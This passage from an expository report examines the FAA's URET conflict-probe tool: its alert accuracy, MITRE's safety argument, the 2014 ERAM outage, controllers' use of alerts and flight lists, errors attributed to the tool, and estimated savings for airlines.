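The real results followed this pattern. Rein and colleagues used the Technical Center's tests, which compared the existing probe with improved settings and algorithms on time-shifted traffic from the Washington and Chicago centers. Each Washington figure is the best result from any run on that measure.

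| Measure | Washington: baseline | Washington: improved | Chicago: baseline | Chicago: improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, counting silences | 91.8% | 96.4% | 87.6% | 94.8% |
| Correct, not counting silences | 10.4% | 19.2% | 11.9% | 24.4% |
| Conflicts caught in time | 91.6% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 98.9% |
| Alerts that were valid | 10.5% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 24.5% |

The probe easily passed the 65 percent threshold on the first measure, but on the second it fell below even the bottom of the confidence interval. Neither result is conclusive. The Washington test gave the probe credit for not issuing alerts about pairs as much as 25 miles apart, which would not have worried a controller. Giving no credit is too harsh, since a controller benefits when the probe issues no alert about a pair that looks close. The experiments behind the threshold also differed in how they counted cases without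 an alert.

The last row matters more to a controller deciding whether to act on an alert. At Washington the improvements cut the number of false alerts for each valid one from about nine to four. But the pooled experiments showed no reliable link between this proportion and people's performance, so Rein and colleagues could not say how many false alerts were too many. Some of the "false" alerts may have been about pairs of aircraft that a controller would want to watch. The researchers recommended asking controllers which encounters mattered and testing different levels of reliability in a realistic simulation.

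The FAA ran a simulation with eight controllers. *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) reports that a technical fault kept the main alert settings the same in every session, so the experiment could not find the minimum reliability the probe needed. The results did suggest that this minimum might be low, because controllers used the probe when its alerts were on the radar display, and performed better with it, even though it was less reliable than the researchers had intended.

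The improved settings helped much less with the near-idle descents into Denver that Gaydos and colleagues simulated. The FAA had asked MITRE whether new settings alone could adapt the in-service probe to these arrivals. In 90 minutes of traffic with 80 aircraft, the probe with its existing settings gave 7 valid alerts and 35 false ones, and missed no conflicts. Of six changes tried separately, only smaller conformance boxes made a difference, reducing the false alerts to 33, and four changes together did no better.

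Gaydos and colleagues concluded that the probe would need better aircraft performance data or a better trajectory model. The scenario's designers deliberately made it hard for controllers, which probably increased the number of false alerts. The probe caught all seven conflicts, but this is weak evidence of its reliability, since a probe that missed a third of all conflicts would still catch all seven about 6 percent of the time.

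### The safety argument

MITRE presented its case for URET's safety in Celio and colleagues' report on the tool's benefits. The report describes features of the design and the trials that together make up a less formal argument than a formal safety case, which would list the ways the system could fail and estimate how likely and how serious each one was.

URET only advised controllers, who remained responsible for separation and had to maintain it by radar. Conflict Alert ran separately in Host. If URET missed a conflict, controllers should have been no worse off than before they had URET, but only if they kept looking for conflicts themselves, and people have a reason to look less carefully when a tool is usually right.

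The FAA also introduced URET in stages. For the first three years of trials, data flowed only from Host to URET, so a fault in URET could not corrupt the flight plans that controllers depended on. After the link became two-way, a controller still had to submit each change. Controllers could also file discrepancy reports for MITRE to investigate, and by 2000 they had filed more than 80 about missed alerts.

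If URET stopped working, controllers could go back to paper strips. Host continued to print a strip for every flight, and each sector decided which ones to post. But Celio and colleagues reported that using URET while fully maintaining the strips was unworkable, because it increased controllers' workload and gave them two sets of data that could disagree. This fallback became weaker as controllers came to rely on URET, because a sector that had stopped updating its strips would have to bring them up to date just when it had lost its main planning tool.

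To show that URET would prevent accidents, MITRE examined past operational errors. In a study of 85 errors at the Atlanta center between 1992 and 1995, 73 percent of the controllers had been unaware that the error was developing. Early alerts might have helped many of them. MITRE then ran URET on recent errors from Indianapolis and Memphis. In the 21 cases for which Host had supplied reliable data, URET gave an average warning of 7 minutes.

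This is the most direct evidence that URET could have prevented real errors, but it covers only 21 cases, and an average can hide some very short warnings. MITRE left out the cases with unreliable Host data, although URET would have had to use that data in service. The replay also could not show whether a busy controller would have noticed the alert among the others on the screen and acted on it.

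Celio and colleagues wrote that errors of which the controller was unaware "should not occur" if controllers scanned consistently for alerts. They made an exception for clearances that create an immediate conflict, because URET might not catch the conflict in time unless the controller had tested the clearance as a trial plan. They also acknowledged that busy controllers may enter fewer of their spoken instructions into the computer. URET would then give less warning as the controllers' workload increased.

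The move into ERAM weakened one part of the argument, because the conflict probe no longer ran separately from flight data processing. An outage at the Los Angeles center on April 30, 2014 showed how checking one flight's path could disrupt the rest of the system. The flight plan for a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft entered and left the center's airspace several times and gave no altitude. A controller entered the usual altitude of about 60,000 feet, but ERAM began checking every altitude from the ground up, according to people familiar with the incident cited in a Reuters report published by Carrier Management (2014). ERAM exceeded its limit on data for a single flight and restarted repeatedly.

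The FAA said ERAM had examined a large number of routes to "de-conflict" the U-2 from lower traffic, which used up memory and interrupted the system's other flight-processing functions. That places the fault in the software that predicts flight paths and keeps aircraft apart, but the FAA did not name the conflict probe. Controllers used a backup system to see the aircraft, and passed flight information to other centers by telephone and on paper slips. ERAM was working again after 46 minutes, and Carrier Management reported no accidents or injuries. The FAA then added memory and required an altitude in every flight plan.

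## How controllers used URET

MITRE's safety argument depended on controllers scanning URET's alerts and acting on them early, as FAA rules required. The evidence that they did so is mixed. Controllers adopted URET widely, but mostly as a replacement for paper strips, and observers in 2004 saw them examine very few of its alerts.

### Field trials and union agreements

In the first trials at Indianapolis, MITRE put a movable URET display near a working sector, and a third person joined the two controllers to operate it. Bolic and Hansen (2002), in *Assessing URET Benefits for Airspace Users*, report that this operator was at first not supposed to tell the controllers about the conflicts URET found, which kept an unproven prototype from influencing live traffic. The rule changed in April 1996, and by December URET was part of the data controller's own position. Controllers in the early trials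 agreed that URET was accurate enough for planning. They asked for changes, including the continuous conflict checks that MITRE soon added, and wanted URET to replace the paper strips.

Once URET was in daily use, controllers filed discrepancy reports about problems with it. According to Celio and colleagues, fewer than 1 percent of these reports concerned false alerts, and MITRE concluded that false alerts were not a primary concern. About 10 percent, or some 80 reports, concerned missed alerts, most of which MITRE attributed to late or misdirected notice.

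That conclusion is doubtful because the percentages are shares of complaints, not of alerts. MITRE asked controllers to file a report when they believed URET was not working as the training had described, and unnecessary yellow alerts were normal behavior for URET. A false alert also took only a few seconds of a controller's time, so controllers had little reason to report it.

The FAA also had to reach agreements with the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union. These gave controllers limited immunity for operational errors made while using URET, and payments for adopting it on time. Corker, Howard and Mooij (2005), in *Adaptation and adoption of technologies*, a San José State University study for the FAA, saw the agreements as a way to postpone the question of whether the tool was useful until it was in service. They had interviewed 21 people involved in en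 route systems, 18 from the FAA and three from MITRE, and concluded that the developers had concentrated much more on how to build URET than on what controllers needed.

Later centers brought URET into use faster than the first ones. Walker (2004), in the MITRE report *Analysis for Enabling Benefits at User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) Field Sites*, found that Cleveland and Kansas City took eight or nine months to bring it into use at every sector, and Washington took 16. The later centers, Jacksonville, Fort Worth and Denver, took four or five. Some of the first centers had made URET voluntary, whereas controllers at the later ones knew they had to use it once they had trained. Walker also credits better training and more reliable software. These figures are based on the number of sectors where URET was in use, so they do not show which of its functions controllers relied on.

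### Replacing the paper strips

Data controllers already spent much of their time posting, marking and rearranging paper strips. One of the people Corker and colleagues interviewed recalled that Indianapolis controllers had told MITRE they had no time for strategic planning unless it could reduce this work, and that MITRE had added the electronic flight list in response. Another interviewee said the FAA had been trying to replace paper strips since the early 1970s and had wanted the list as much as the probe.

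Keeping full strips alongside URET added work, because a controller had to mark each change on paper and enter it in the computer. Each amendment also made Host print new strips for sectors later on the route, where someone had to post them. The two-way link with Host removed much of the duplication, because an amendment sent from URET also updated the flight lists in the other sectors.

FAA rules later made URET's list the sector team's primary source of flight data. Sectors still had to post paper strips for flights outside radar coverage, and could use them where safety or efficiency required it. One interviewee told Corker and colleagues in 2004 that the FAA had never intended URET to replace paper.

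Controllers considered the flight list one of URET's best features. At Jacksonville, where summer storms force many reroutes, they told MITRE's visitors that the old system had printed too many strips. But the strips had done some things that the list did not. Controllers had known a route had changed when a new strip was printed. URET's list updated the route without alerting them, and Walker found that they sometimes kept planning around the old one until it was too late. Controllers had also marked the strips to communicate without speaking. URET had a space for typed notes, but the FAA set no standard for using it, and some controllers left it empty.

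The list, URET's most popular feature, saved so much work that centers staffed sectors with one controller more often and for longer. MITRE had not expected this, and had designed the probe for the data controller, whose position was now empty more often. The remaining controller had to watch the radar and talk to pilots, and could use URET only through a separate screen, keyboard and trackball.

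### How often controllers examined alerts

In 2004, Corker and colleagues observed 192 controllers in 18 sectors at the Cleveland, Kansas City, Washington and Indianapolis centers. URET displayed an average of 8 to 24 alerts an hour, which would come to about 400 to 1,150 over 48 hours. Controllers used URET to examine eight of them, or roughly 1 to 2 percent. Without being asked to demonstrate the function, they checked a proposed route 24 times, or about once every two hours.

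The count of eight understates how many alerts controllers noticed. A controller could see a red alert on the list, glance at the radar display and decide that the aircraft would pass safely, and an observer would have nothing to record. The 24 route checks are stronger evidence, because a controller has to enter a route in URET to check it. They suggest that controllers seldom used a function that the FAA considered one of URET's main benefits.

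All four centers were also among the first to receive the production version. Walker found that training at these centers had put little emphasis on what to do about a predicted conflict, and that many controllers had forgotten how to use the probe by the time they felt ready to try it. Use may have been higher at centers that started later.

Controllers told the observers that URET gave too many false alerts, especially in sectors where many aircraft were climbing or descending. They trusted the probe least in these sectors, although it might have helped most there because many operational errors happen in them. In heavy traffic, controllers turned more aircraft off their routes without entering the turns, so URET gave more alerts for conflicts they already planned to avoid. Some controllers also trusted their own judgment over URET's because they would be held responsible for any mistake.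 One said, "I'm the one that gets the deal" ("deal" is controllers' slang for an operational error). The observers never saw a controller who was working alone use URET to evaluate a route.

MITRE's own staff reached a similar conclusion when they visited centers in 2003 and 2004. Walker wrote that many controllers did not pay systematic attention to the alerts, and gave several further reasons:

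- Many alerts came too early for a radar controller, who was concerned with aircraft already in the sector.
- The flight list did not show which other aircraft was involved in a conflict.
- Some data controllers spent most of their time watching the radar display to support their partner. The training materials had warned them not to neglect the radar controller while working on a trial plan.

Controllers also rarely asked the previous sector to resolve a conflict before the aircraft reached them. They did not know how busy that sector was, and it was less work to wait for the aircraft and then turn it. Walker reports that alerts came 12 minutes ahead on average. Acting that early allows a smaller maneuver, so controllers who waited lost much of the advantage of the long warning.

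The favorable and critical accounts are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem. MITRE's early reports relied partly on the lack of complaints, and came from two centers whose controllers had helped shape the prototype for years. Corker and colleagues counted what controllers did with the production version, at centers where many had used it for only two years. MITRE and Corker's group both found that controllers liked the flight list and the one-click route changes. Walker's account of the neglected alerts is more credible because MITRE had an interest in showing that URET was a success.

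Later evidence mostly agrees, though little of it comes from ERAM in daily service. Zingale, Willems and colleagues wrote in *Separation Management (SepMan 2)* (2012) that controllers varied widely in how much they used URET. Rein and colleagues reported that controllers generally believed the probe gave too many false or nuisance alerts. They also thought that a controller working alone in heavy traffic would look at the data controller's screen very little or not at all. There appears to be no published count from ERAM comparable to the one from 2004, so it is unclear whether controllers now use the probe more.

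### Errors attributed to URET

As URET reached the first centers, some people claimed it was causing more operational errors. Corker and colleagues checked this by reading the error reports from Memphis and Indianapolis for 1999 to 2002, and from Cleveland and Kansas City for 2001 and 2002. They found no systematic rise in errors.

| Center | Errors in 2001 | Attributed to URET | Errors in 2002 | Attributed to URET |
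|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | 42 | 0 | 22 | 7 |
| Indianapolis | 46 | 0 | 61 | 15 |
| Cleveland | 61 | 0 | 62 | 14 |
| Kansas City | 28 | not given | 23 | 10 |

Cleveland and Kansas City provide the clearest comparison because they started using URET around the beginning of 2002, and errors there hardly changed. Memphis and Indianapolis had used the prototype throughout, so their figures compare one version of URET with another. The study did not adjust for traffic volume, and two years of data from two centers were too little to detect a small increase or decrease in errors.

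In 2002, 46 of the 168 errors, or 27 percent, were attributed to URET. The share could be as high as 33 percent, because the study's breakdown for Cleveland leaves out ten errors. At Memphis, Indianapolis and Cleveland together, errors attributed to URET rose from none to 36 in a year, while total errors fell from 149 to 145. If URET had simply added 36 errors, the total should have risen. The union agreement may have encouraged controllers to mention URET, because they had immunity only if it was in use. URET may also have caused some new errors and prevented a similar number of others. The FAA's review, which Walker cites, had found by 2003 that none of the new tools was the main cause of any error, but this does not rule out a contributing role.

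The most common cause of the errors attributed to URET was visual search, meaning that the controller had trouble finding a flight on the list. The study gives its share as 40, 46 and 48 percent in different places, and 46 percent matches 21 of the 46 errors from 2002. Communication problems were the second most common cause, at 24 percent.

Corker and colleagues traced the search problem to the way controllers sorted the list. Arranging flights by hand, as controllers had with paper strips, took more work as traffic increased. When URET sorted flights by their time in the sector, entries moved while the controller was looking elsewhere. Sorting by call sign made flights easier to find but grouped those of the same airline, which made them easier to confuse. About half of the controllers observed sorted by call sign. A software fault also made the list disappear or jump for a second or two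 when a new flight appeared. MITRE's Walker reports that an upgrade fixed this by the end of 2003, after the errors in the study had occurred, so the list may have caused fewer problems later.

The observers also noticed a hazard in how radar controllers entered clearances. A controller could select a new altitude, speed or heading from a menu on the radar display, which sent the change straight to Host. Three times in 48 hours, an observer saw a controller enter a clearance that the pilot had not yet received. Making the entry could lead the controller to think the clearance had been issued, and the data controller had no easy way to notice that it had not been. Meanwhile, the computer would predict a path that the crew had not been told to fly. Some controllers may have entered the change only a few seconds before speaking, and the study does not give the length of the delays. Corker and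 colleagues nevertheless considered this kind of mistake very likely.

### Showing alerts to the radar controller

MITRE had put URET at the data controller's position partly because the radar side had little room for anything new. The spread of one-person sectors weakened the case for putting it there. In 2004 Walker described a proposed design that would mark predicted conflicts in the data block, the label beside each aircraft on the radar display. Menus would show which changes of altitude, route or speed were free of conflicts, and new settings would cut the number of alerts by about 20 percent. The main objection was that false alerts might distract controllers.

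Zingale and colleagues ran a simulation with 18 controllers, 12 of them retired, in which the probe's alerts appeared either on the data controller's screen alone or on the radar controller's screen as well. They also varied the format of the alerts. In one version, the radar controller saw only conflicts in which the aircraft would come within 6 miles of each other in the next 6 minutes. Radar controllers viewed a higher proportion of the alerts in that version and preferred it. They also preferred to see alerts in the data block rather than in a separate list. None of the arrangements significantly affected safety or efficiency.

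The later simulation by Willems and colleagues was more encouraging, because the probe improved performance when it was on the radar display. The controllers did not use the probe when its alerts appeared only on the data side. They found the large number of yellow alerts distracting, although they wanted some information about aircraft that would pass close to the limit. The researchers expected controllers to accept a display with only red alerts.

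It is unclear whether the FAA ever put the radar-side probe into service. In 2016 Willems and colleagues still described it as something the agency might introduce. That year the FAA also postponed its final investment decision on a package called ERAM Sector Enhancements until September, because replacing ERAM's aging equipment was more urgent, according to the *ERAM Article 13 rep report* (2016) by PASS, the technicians' union. The package may have included the radar-side probe.

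### Benefits to airlines

Like AERA before it, URET was supposed to save fuel by making many route and altitude restrictions unnecessary. Celio and colleagues cite a simulation that reran the flights of May 3, 1995 on the best routes for the wind, with no restrictions except within 20 miles of the airports. Over a year, this would have saved airlines $620 million. MITRE thought a full conflict probe with help in resolving conflicts could achieve 30 to 50 percent of these savings, or about $190 million to $310 million. That estimate was based on experience with the prototype and on controllers' opinions.

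Changes to the restrictions were modest. Indianapolis used URET to test its altitude limits and then removed or relaxed several, which saved airlines about $950,000 a year. By 2004 no center was testing further changes, partly because the FAA lacked money for the overtime that extra training would require.

Most of the measured benefit came from shorter routes. Controllers entered many more amendments sending aircraft directly to a point further along their route, and Walker estimated that these would save airlines $230 million a year once URET was in use nationwide. Walker multiplied the increase in amendments by an average saving of 4.5 miles each, and then by $7 a mile. Some of the additional amendments may have been shortcuts that controllers previously gave by radio without entering them. Bolic and Hansen note that the recorded savings from amendments rose sharply between May 1999 and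 May 2000, while the extra distance that aircraft flew across the Indianapolis and Memphis centers, compared with a straight line, increased slightly. The distance figure, also an FAA measure, is a reason for caution about the estimated savings.

Bolic and Hansen, at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to separate URET's effect from other changes. They compared flight times in February to July 1999, mostly before the two-way link with Host, with the same months of 2000. They then compared the change for flights crossing Indianapolis or Memphis airspace with that for flights elsewhere. Departure delays fell by an additional 0.5 to 3 minutes on the URET routes, depending on the method and the month. Time in the air fell by 0.2 to 0.5 minutes under one method and did not change significantly under the other.

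The departure result is large, but URET may not explain all of it. Weather differed between the two years, and on a given day bad weather over the URET centers could outweigh any effect of the tool. URET was already in daily use in 1999, so the comparison reflects the two-way link and longer operating hours rather than URET's introduction. Bolic and Hansen suggest, but did not test, that controllers with URET could reroute flights around storms more easily and accept aircraft with less space between them, so fewer flights had to wait on the ground.
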